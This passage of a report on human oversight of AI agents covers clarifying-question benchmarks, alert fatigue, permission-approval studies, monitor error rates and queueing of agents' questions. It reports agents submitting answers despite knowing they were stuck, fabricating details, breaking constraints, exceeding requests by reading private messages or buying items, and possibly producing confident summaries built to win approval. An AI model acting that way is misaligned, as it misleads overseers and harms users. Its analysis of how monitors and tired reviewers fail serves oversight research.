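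*LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, used a model to judge the agents' questions. GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs.

### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question that identified a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end it received up to one more point, in proportion to the share of blockers it had found. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short account of the same work, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks, and that pass rates also rose. A model trained on only one kind of task improved on the other too, which suggests that it had learned something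 general about gaps. The test sets had only 30 tasks of each kind.

These rewards imply a value for a person's time. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 points, plus 0.25 at the end. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new blocker is above about 15%. Busy supervisors would want agents to ask only when the chance is higher, and a larger penalty for irrelevant questions would encourage that.

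Every task in HiL-Bench has blockers, so an agent that always assumes something is missing will be right every time. *CLEAT* (2026), another training method, avoids this by mixing vague instructions with complete ones. The trained agent asked for clarification on 86% of the vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

The share of jobs with a real gap greatly affects how many of an agent's questions are useful. Suppose one purchasing job in 20 has a real gap, and an agent asks in 60% of those jobs and 5% of the others. In 1,000 jobs, it would ask 30 useful questions and about 48 needless ones.

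### Questions and interruptions in real use

The most detailed field data come from Anthropic, which found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often as tasks get harder. In a later post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic adds that users interrupt only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. On complex tasks, then, Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it.

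Users' reasons for interrupting Claude roughly indicate which questions it should have asked. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, so they supply context or corrections in roughly 3% of turns.

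The true number of missed questions could be lower, because some of those corrections concern plain mistakes that Claude had no reason to ask about. It could also be higher, because users can't interrupt over a gap they haven't noticed.

Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Less intervention didn't mean worse work in this group, although the staff may also have learned to give better instructions.

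Among customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. If agents in that software also ask more questions on complex tasks, as Claude Code does, they ask the most when a person is least likely to be present.

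### Why an agent may fail to ask

Overconfidence is the explanation with the most direct evidence, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured it. An agent that estimates its accuracy at 97% when it is actually 78% is unlikely to ask.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice missing or vague information. It used 48 tasks in which information about the goal, the context or the constraints was blurred or removed, and ran five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents finished far fewer tasks when the goal was unclear. When the constraints were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

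Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so the researchers estimated the effect of answers by replacing each run in which an agent asked something with the same system's results under full instructions. By this estimate, answers would have let the agents finish much of the unfinished work but would have prevented few of the violations.

An agent may be less likely to ask about a missing rule than a missing goal, because it can keep working without the rule. A purchasing agent that has never heard of a one-year limit on contracts can sign a three-year contract without running into anything that would make it ask. However good the agent is at asking, the ordering software needs an approval gate for such rules.

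Agents sometimes recognise that they are stuck and submit an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues report that Claude did this in 45% of failures in which it pursued the wrong aim or made something up. That figure comes from 20 database failures in runs where Claude had no human to ask. When Claude could ask, it did this in 8 out of 20 such failures, compared with 12 out of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 out of 35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These numbers don't show that the habit is peculiar to Claude.

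The software around the model can also discourage questions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products. With default settings, GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3% in Claude Code. The same models had passed 29% and 27% in the benchmark's own harness, where the agent is told that a knowledgeable human is available. Some of the products discouraged or blocked questions once the agent moved from planning to implementation.

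Better instructions and an extra tool for asking raised Codex to 53% but Claude Code only to 15%. Codex responded strongly to a warning that it would fail if it didn't ask, while Claude Code responded more when the researchers withdrew its permission to infer answers from existing code. Huang and colleagues found that how often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses than between models. A manufacturer should therefore test the whole product it plans to use, because a model's benchmark score may not hold in that product.

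Training that rewards finishing is a plausible cause of the shortage of questions, but the evidence is only indirect. If agents get credit for completing a task and none for asking a good question, one that guesses correctly gets as much credit as one that asks first. The results for Qwen3 32B show that rewarding questions produces better ones. Anthropic also puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause. But neither shows that rewards for finishing caused the shortage. Testing that would require training two copies of a model, one with such rewards and one without, and comparing how often they ask.

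### From one agent to a group

In a group, an agent may also fail to ask because it treats another agent's answer as authoritative. The evidence for this comes mostly from individual cases, such as when other agents in the AI Village took a file as proof of a contact list. The closest thing to a controlled test is *Lost in Delegation* (2026), which compares single search agents with set-ups in which an orchestrator passes the user's question to an executor.

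On questions about books, orchestrators added more of their own information to the request than single agents added to their searches, and some of it was wrong. In one example, the executor correctly answered the question it received, but that question differed from the one the user had asked. In another, the executor guessed "1913" and the orchestrator gave that guess as its final answer.

The study is about search, so it doesn't measure whether the agents would have asked a person. But it shows how an agent can fill in a missing detail before anyone has a chance to ask about it. If a supervisor orders "the usual steel" and the orchestrator adds a grade, the subagent receives an instruction that seems complete. The orchestrator could mark the details it added so that the subagent can ask about them.

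Questions can also get lost before they reach a human. In HiL-Bench, agents ask the simulated human directly, but a subagent may be able to ask only its orchestrator. If a subagent notices half of all gaps, and two agents between it and the human supervisor each pass on 80% of the questions they receive, the supervisor hears about only 32% of the gaps.

Instead of asking a human, an agent can hand the question to a more capable agent. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies this approach, mainly in simulation. It works only if the weaker agent can estimate its own chance of success, so it also fails when that agent is overconfident. And even a very capable agent can't know a preference that the supervisor never wrote down.

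The simulated human is also easier to work with than a real one. It answers at once, always has the right answer and has no other work. With a real person, questions from several agents compete for the same attention, as *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out. Benchmarks of long tasks also don't vary the point at which the agent asks, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). This matters in a group that works for days, because if an agent guesses and only asks on the second day, twenty other agents may already have built on its guess.

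Single-agent scores are therefore probably too optimistic for long exchanges between agents. One advantage of groups is that one agent may notice a gap that another missed. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, leading models reliably told the accountable person when a teammate invited them to join in misconduct, but agents in a real incident at OpenAI in July 2026 did not call for help.

Nobody seems to have published a test that plants gaps in the instructions to a long-running group of agents and records which gaps the agents raise with a person. The manufacturer could run a small test itself by leaving the delivery site out of 20 trial orders, giving them to the orchestrator, and counting how many times the agents ask a supervisor about the site before a purchasing agent commits to an address.

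## How too many alerts weaken human review

A question from an agent or an alert from a monitor helps only if the person who receives it pays attention. People pay less attention when most of the messages they receive require no response, and even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose 10 of the purchasing agents' 10,000 daily actions are seriously harmful. A monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Each day, the supervisors receive 9 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so about 96% of the alerts are false.

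The precision of the monitor, meaning the share of its alerts that are correct, depends on how common harmful actions are. If a share *h* of all actions is harmful, and the monitor flags a share *m* of the harmful actions and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

precision = *hm* / (*hm* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

In the example, precision is 4.3%. Catching every harmful action would raise it only to 4.8%, but cutting the monitor's false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 31%.

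The supervisors have enough time for 209 alerts, which at a minute each take three and a half hours, or less than two hours per supervisor. But a supervisor who dismissed every alert unread would be right 96% of the time, and might not find out about the other 4% until the damage appeared.

### Volume, repetition and low precision

Clinicians were getting too many alerts long before AI agents existed, because prescribing software warns them about drug interactions and allergies. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many overrides are justified, so these figures alone don't measure inattention.

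Ancker and colleagues studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no difference.

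Limited time could explain much of the 30% drop without any loss of attention. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician has time to act on only one, a rise to 4.2 reminders lowers the acceptance rate by 24%, even if the clinician reads them all. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed later copies 88% of the time, which could be due to inattention or to a good reason that still applied. Either way, a monitor shouldn't send the same alert twice unless something has changed.

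It is less clear that people become less responsive to an alert over months. Ancker and colleagues tracked six new reminders and found that responses peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Patients seen later had probably already been vaccinated. But Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

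The effect of low precision is easier to isolate, because experimenters can control how often a target appears in a set of images. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In a screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. One likely reason is boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attribute most such misses to wandering attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

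When a supervisor works through a queue of alerts, the targets are harmful actions, and their frequency is the monitor's precision. The monitor makes harmful actions easier to find because they are 4.3% of alerts but only 0.1% of all actions. Even so, 4.3% is still low. The exact miss rates for images may not apply to purchase orders.

Hospital studies also suggest that too many alerts weaken human review, though their designs are weaker. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, reports that 30 of the 48 studies it covers found mainly negative effects of alerts from wearable monitors. False alarms and alerts that nobody could act on led some staff to ignore alarms or switch them off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more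 than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. Busier wards probably have more alerts and also tire nurses more, so this comparison can't establish that the number of alerts was the cause. Security analysts, who watch company networks for intrusions, also suffer from alert fatigue.

The causal evidence is strongest for low precision, because experimenters changed how often targets appeared and kept the task the same. Most of the evidence on alert volume and repetition compares people who also differed in other ways.

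### How people review agents' requests

Claude Code required users to approve most actions by default until August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode, an automated filter, the default on most plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% given in an earlier post.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. In the purchasing example, a perfect supervisor would let 96% of the flagged actions go ahead. To measure reviewers' attention, somebody has to plant requests that a careful person would refuse.

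Anthropic tested human review with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% of those that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

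Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had less to lose than people who work on their own projects. The testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. The gap is so large that these objections are unlikely to explain all of it. At the testers' average rate, the purchasing supervisors would stop about one of the nine harmful actions the monitor flags each day.

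People did much better in an experiment with a higher share of bad requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these. The higher share of bad requests (39%, compared with one in a whole session) may have kept them alert, but the short session and plain-language actions may also have helped.

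Other participants in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and approved 67% of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. They blocked only about 40% of all excessive actions but felt as much in control as the rest of the participants, so a supervisor's confidence in an oversight arrangement is poor evidence that it works.

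Developers admit to similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, the share was still 61%. It was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among the rest, so knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. The gap may exist because heavy users hear about more problems, but it remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

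Some people stop reviewing requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and links 80 of them to automatic approval. Another 31 involved requests that didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the program does. A rested reviewer would have approved many of these requests too, so reducing the number of requests would not have prevented that harm on its own.

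Review also changes over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from agents in public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first tenth to the last, comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

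The researchers favour habituation as the explanation because they think a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, the number of comments is a weak measure of inspection, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and the researchers did not measure whether the agents' code improved.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers tire, sending them more actions to review can let more harm through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with 125 actions by coding agents, many deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model gives each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen threshold goes to a human reviewer.

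The reviewer in the model makes no mistakes up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%:

reliability after *n* reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, 50% reliable after 50, and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards. A dangerous action can get through because the filter lets it pass without review or because the tired reviewer approves it. Sending a larger share of actions to the reviewer (a higher escalation rate) reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second.

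| Capacity | Escalation rate with least harm | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, asking about every action lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% at the best rate of asking. Turan also notes that attackers could exploit a tired reviewer.

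The study had no human reviewers. Its result comes almost entirely from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed. To measure how much people disagree about risk, three AI personas (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance) labelled the actions in place of human reviewers. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The harm figures rely on Turan's own labels.

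The order of review also matters. In this model, reviewing a safe action does harm only by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer reviewed the riskiest actions first, escalating the rest afterwards could do no harm.

Anthropic's testers also performed worse as requests accumulated, which supports the general shape of the curve. But they refused only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is worse than Turan's reviewer at the point of exhaustion. The best escalation rate in the table (64% or 72%) also doesn't apply to the purchasing department, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, compared with one in a thousand of the purchasing agents' actions.

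### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents causes not only fatigue, which rest relieves, but also lasting damage to the abilities that supervision requires. The paper builds on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". Automation takes over the routine work that maintains operators' skills, but leaves them to handle the rare failures, which require the most skill.

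The argument begins with the user, who has to get a job done and check the agent at the same time. The agent produces more text than the user can read, so the user takes shortcuts, such as trusting the agent to follow its stated plan. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, makes these shortcuts more likely. The user also loses practice with every decision left to the agent. A purchasing supervisor who hasn't negotiated a steel contract for three years may no longer recognise an unusual penalty clause.

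Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, they may train agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, and tired users would then approve even more.

Some of these steps are better supported than others. The studies of alerts and permission requests provide good evidence of inattention, but the evidence for lasting loss of skill is thinner. It includes self-reports and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding is weak evidence about their ability to judge an agent's actions. The effect of training on approvals is a hypothesis.

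One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, but an agent asks the user to approve actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Neither side has long-term data on people who supervise agents.

### Evidence on the proposed remedies

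Mitchell and colleagues recommend many remedies, including rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and separating the person who oversees an agent from the person who benefits from its output. They don't test these remedies, but other studies give some indication of which are likely to work.

Rotation should help if attention fades within a session, as it did among Anthropic's testers. In that case, short turns make sense, perhaps 50 alerts followed by different work. There is less reason to move people to new roles every few months, since most of the new reminders that Ancker and colleagues tracked did not lose their effect over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues recommend rotation but did not test it. A drawback in the purchasing department is that a supervisor who has just arrived from packaging knows less about metals.

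Practicing without AI could preserve the knowledge people need to judge a contract, but it probably won't keep them alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews research which found that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss targets more often when they are rare. The supervisors might spend one morning a month negotiating orders themselves, but they would need some other protection against inattention.

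A supervisor whose bonus depends on fast orders has a reason to approve them. Separating the roles removes that incentive, but it isn't enough on its own. Anthropic's testers had no stake in the code and still approved most of the dangerous commands, although they may have wanted to finish the session. A second reviewer is another option, but Becker and colleagues point out that experiments have given conflicting results on whether two searchers miss fewer rare targets than one.

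Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, have better support. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, they added 50 displays that all contained a T and, after each one, told the students where the T was. In that version, students found more of the Ts in the original displays, with almost no increase in false alarms.

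A later experiment suggests that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone. The added displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach the same share in a queue of 209 alerts with 9 real ones, the manufacturer would have to plant 58 harmful-looking orders a day, and the supervisors would need almost another hour to review them.

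The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. When the students looked for two letters, they improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the added displays. Planted orders with absurd prices would therefore do little to help a supervisor notice a three-year contract. They would still let the manufacturer measure how many absurdly priced orders the supervisors catch, which it can't learn from an approval rate.

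Some more intuitive remedies have failed in experiments cited by Becker and colleagues. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect of rarity, and showing them the areas they had not yet looked at did not reduce it. A countdown on the "approve" button may therefore achieve little. Giving reviewers something concrete to inspect might help more. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who looked at the exact changes to files were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, though this may be because careful people do both.

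### Whether better filtering can preserve attention

Many of these remedies try to help people cope with a long queue, but better filtering can shorten it. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks as part of the solution, but argue that better tools can't replace breaks, training and suitable staffing.

Anthropic has published error rates for an early version of its auto mode filter. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful actions in a set of real cases. A slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Auto mode blocks an action and lets the agent try another way before it involves a person, but the same rates can show what the purchasing supervisors would receive if every flagged action became an alert.

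| Monitor | Alerts a day | Harmful actions flagged, out of 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor in the example | 209 | 9.0 | 4.3% |
| Anthropic's first stage | 858 | 9.3 | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's two stages together | 48 | 8.3 | 17% |

The second stage removes 810 alerts a day but misses one more harmful action. That is worthwhile if the shorter queue makes the supervisors even slightly more attentive. If they would recognise 40% of the harmful actions among 858 alerts, they would need to recognise 45% among 48 to catch the same number. On Turan's assumed curve with a capacity of 25, two supervisors sharing 209 alerts would stop about five of the nine flagged harmful actions, but with 48 alerts they would stop all the harmful actions that reached them. However, the miss rate of 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

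It is less certain that people become more attentive when a filter shortens the queue. In Ancker and colleagues' summary of earlier research, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before a hospital withdrew irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The pharmacists may have paid more attention, but the rate could also have fallen without any change in their behaviour. If the hospital had withdrawn half of the alerts, and the pharmacists had been overriding all of those, the rate would have dropped from 93% to 86%.

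Yan tested filtering more directly. In one version of the experiment, a model approved eight of the harmless actions and left the participant to decide on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, compared with 59.6% when they reviewed all 18 actions. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the improvement that filtering should bring. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone. Some errors also came from poor judgement, since most participants saw nothing wrong with an unrequested call to the airport.

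Claude Code users still exercise judgement over larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests. The gap isn't a precise measure of attention, because a plan gives people more to disagree with. But it suggests that the purchasing agents should ask a human to approve one negotiating plan for a supplier, with its price range and contract length, rather than twenty separate messages.

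A filter can also be so much better than its human reviewers that they add almost nothing. In Anthropic's test, the testers caught only six dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed. The testers and the filter together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the filter alone. Reviewers who know the business would add more, particularly for actions that are harmful because of something the filter can't see, such as a supplier's history of late deliveries.

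The supervisors never see what the filter misses. At the two-stage rates, 1.7 harmful actions a day would pass unflagged among about 9,950 others. If the supervisors checked 50 unflagged actions a day at random, they would find a harmful one about once every four months. Planted orders would reveal weaknesses in the filter much sooner, and the ones it flagged would also help keep the supervisors alert. Adding five planted orders a day to a queue of 48 alerts would raise the share of harmful-looking orders to 25%.

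## Sharing one person's attention among many agents

Even if the two purchasing supervisors never tired and judged every question correctly, each could answer only one question at a time, so every question would make other agents wait. A rule designed for one agent doesn't account for that delay, which among forty agents can do more harm than the errors the rule prevents.

### How waiting grows as demand nears capacity

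Each supervisor looks after 20 agents, and an answer takes six minutes on average, so a supervisor can give at most 80 answers in an eight-hour day. If each agent asks two questions a day, the supervisor is busy half the time. Some questions still have to wait, because agents don't space them evenly.

If questions arrive at random and the length of an answer also varies at random (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), queueing theory gives a simple result. Let *s* be the average time an answer takes and *u* the share of the day that the supervisor is busy. The average time from asking to receiving a full answer is

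*s* / (1 − *u*).

One more question also lengthens the wait for other agents, by a combined total of *su*/(1 − *u*)².

| Questions per agent per day | Supervisor busy | Average time to an answer | Extra waiting that one more question causes others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 3 | 75% | 24 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| 3.6 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| 3.8 | 95% | 2 hours | 38 hours |

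The number of questions less than doubles from the first row to the last, but the time to an answer grows tenfold. These are long-run averages, and a queue that starts empty each morning would not reach the longest of them in one day. If questions arrive faster than the person can answer them, the wait has no stable average. At five questions per agent, 20 questions would be left unanswered every evening.

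The last column shows why the cost rule for a single agent fails here. With the same costs as before ($10 for a review, $10 for each hour of delay and $400 for a wrong order), an agent at 90% load that counts only the review and its own one-hour wait asks whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. But its question also makes others wait a total of nine hours, which costs another $90. When that delay is included, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 27.5%. An agent that ignores the delay to others and is 90% sure of its order would therefore ask, at a total cost of $110, to avoid an expected loss of $40.

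If both supervisors took questions from one queue at 90% load, the average time to an answer would fall from an hour to about 32 minutes, because neither would sit idle while the other had a backlog. As with rotation, the drawback is that supervisors would answer questions about products they know less well.

### When an agent should search, work or ask

Instead of asking the supervisor a question, an agent can look for the answer in old orders or emails, though the search takes time and may fail. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang model the choice between searching and asking for several agents that share one person. To complete its one task, each agent must learn a missing fact, such as the latest acceptable delivery date, and finish the work that doesn't depend on that fact, such as comparing suppliers' total costs.

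Time is divided into periods. In each one, an agent can search the records, do a unit of its other work, or wait. It can also submit a question, which stays open while the agent does other things. The person is available in each period with probability *a* and, when available, answers at most one question. Delay, searches, interruptions and answers all carry penalties, and a central controller tries to minimise the total.

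Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the missing fact, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ).

The numerator is the chance that the fact is on record, the first *k* searches miss it, and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that the first *k* searches all fail, either because the fact isn't on record or because they missed it. If there is a 60% chance that the fact is on record, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. The next search's chance of success falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, because each failure makes it more likely that nobody wrote the fact down.

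An agent that has asked and has no other work should keep searching while the person is away, as long as

*q*(*k*) × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*.

Here *η* is the cost of the person's answer, *w* the cost of one period of delay and *c* the cost of a search. A successful search saves the cost of the answer and of an average wait of 1/*a* periods. If *η* = *w* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and the person is available half the time (*a* = 0.5), success saves 3, so a search is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 3.3%. In the example, the agent should stop searching after five failed searches.

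How long an agent should search before asking a person depends on how bad an interruption is compared with a delay of one period. If the interruption is up to 1.5 times as bad, the agent should ask at once. If it is eight times as bad, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

Having other work to do can make it better for an agent to ask earlier. Wang, Liu and Wang compare two agents in a case where a fact has a 50% chance of being on record and one search settles whether it is. The agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. The agent with a unit of work left should ask immediately and do that work if the person is available to answer. It loses little by waiting because it has something useful to do, while a search would take time away from the work. The person then answers 75% of the time instead of 50%.

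Agents should also be able to withdraw a question when they find the answer themselves. In the same example, this lowers the expected total cost only slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55. The chance that the person has to answer also rises from 50% to 75%, because asking no longer means giving up the search. A manufacturer that judged its agents by how rarely they ask would count both improvements as failures.

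### Which question to answer first

Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no method of scoring each question separately, perhaps for urgency, and answering the highest first is always optimal, because the best choice depends on which other questions are waiting.

Their example, in purchasing terms, has three orders and a supervisor who is always available. Delaying order A costs 4 per period, and there is a 75% chance that the records contain the fact its agent needs. Delaying order B costs 1 per period, with a 10% chance that the fact is in the records. Delaying order C costs 0.5 per period, and only the supervisor knows the answer. If only A and B are waiting, the supervisor should answer A first. If C is waiting too, the supervisor should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the records in the meantime, which frees the supervisor for C. The total expected cost is then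 7.36, compared with 7.65 if the supervisor starts with A. The difference is only about 4%, so sorting by urgency can still be a reasonable shortcut.

Finding the best plan exactly becomes impractical as tasks are added, since the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) approximates it in four steps:

1. For each task, calculate the lowest expected cost if it had a person to itself.
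2. For each pair of tasks, calculate the lowest expected cost if the two shared one person. The amount by which this exceeds the sum of their separate costs is the pair's "price of shared attention".
3. Estimate the future cost of the whole group by adding up all the separate costs and all the pairwise prices.
4. In each period, choose the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost, then repeat with the new situation.

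If two agents have no other work and only the person can help them, one of their tasks must go second. The loss from sharing the person's attention is then the smaller of the two tasks' losses per unit of time, multiplied by the average wait, 1/*a*, where *a* is the fraction of time the person is available. For example, if delay loses 4 per unit of time on one task and 1 on the other, and the person is available half the time, the loss from sharing is 2.

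PCP is optimal when at most two facts are still missing. When no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the optimum. PCP has no general guarantee for larger groups in which searches can still help, but in tests on 864 synthetic groups of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and at most 1.87% above it.

It saved between 18% and 31% on average compared with three simple rules. The best of these always asked about the most urgent task. The others asked in random order, or searched once and then asked. Most of the saving comes from choosing well between searching and asking. A policy that did this for each agent without considering the others was only 1.24% above the optimum in these small groups. Accounting for the shared person matters more in larger groups, and PCP's advantage over that policy grew to 12% with 48 tasks.

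The researchers also ran PCP with real agents, built on GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had four suppliers to choose from and had to pick the cheapest one that could meet a deadline missing from its instructions. A script played the human. Some of the documents were decoys, such as drafts and requirements for other purchases. The agents chose correctly every time, under every policy, so any difference in cost came from coordination.

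When searches were expensive and the person was always available, PCP did no better than always asking. When the person was available a quarter of the time, PCP's average cost was 11% lower than that of the policy that ignored sharing. That difference could easily be chance, because there were ten groups per setting and results varied widely between them, although the model had predicted a similar saving of 9%.

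The model assumes that answers and successful searches are always correct, and that agents never act on a guess. Real agents often guess, as the benchmarks of missing information show. The model also treats availability in each period as independent of the last, whereas a real supervisor might clear ten questions in one sitting and then attend a two-hour meeting. Finally, it assumes that the controller knows all the probabilities. When the researchers gave PCP wrong values, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but in one group the cost was 10% above the optimum.

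A manufacturer could adopt the main ideas without the full algorithm. It could send all questions through one queue, let agents search and work while they wait, and let them withdraw questions. It could also raise the threshold for new questions when the queue gets long.

### How many robots one operator can supervise

Robotics researchers faced a similar problem before language models existed. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep working. If a robot can work alone for *N* minutes and then needs *I* minutes of attention, the fan-out is

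(*N* + *I*) / *I*.

If a purchasing agent works alone for 54 minutes and then needs six minutes of a supervisor's time, the fan-out is ten, meaning the supervisor can look after ten such agents. To look after 20, the supervisor would need each agent to work alone for 114 minutes at a time.

The formula assumes that robots never need help at the same time. If ten agents need help at random moments, each request takes about 18 minutes to resolve instead of six, even though the supervisor is idle 17% of the time. Switching between agents also takes time. If the supervisor needs three minutes to recall what an agent was doing, each contact takes nine minutes and the fan-out drops from ten to seven. Cummings and Mitchell later added waiting times to the formula for drones, including the time before the operator notices that a drone needs help.

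Noticing when an agent has gone wrong is a serious problem with software agents. A person can see that a robot stuck against a wall has stopped, but a software agent that has misread a contract keeps working. Fan-out, the number of agents a person can keep busy, may therefore be much larger than the number whose mistakes that person would catch.

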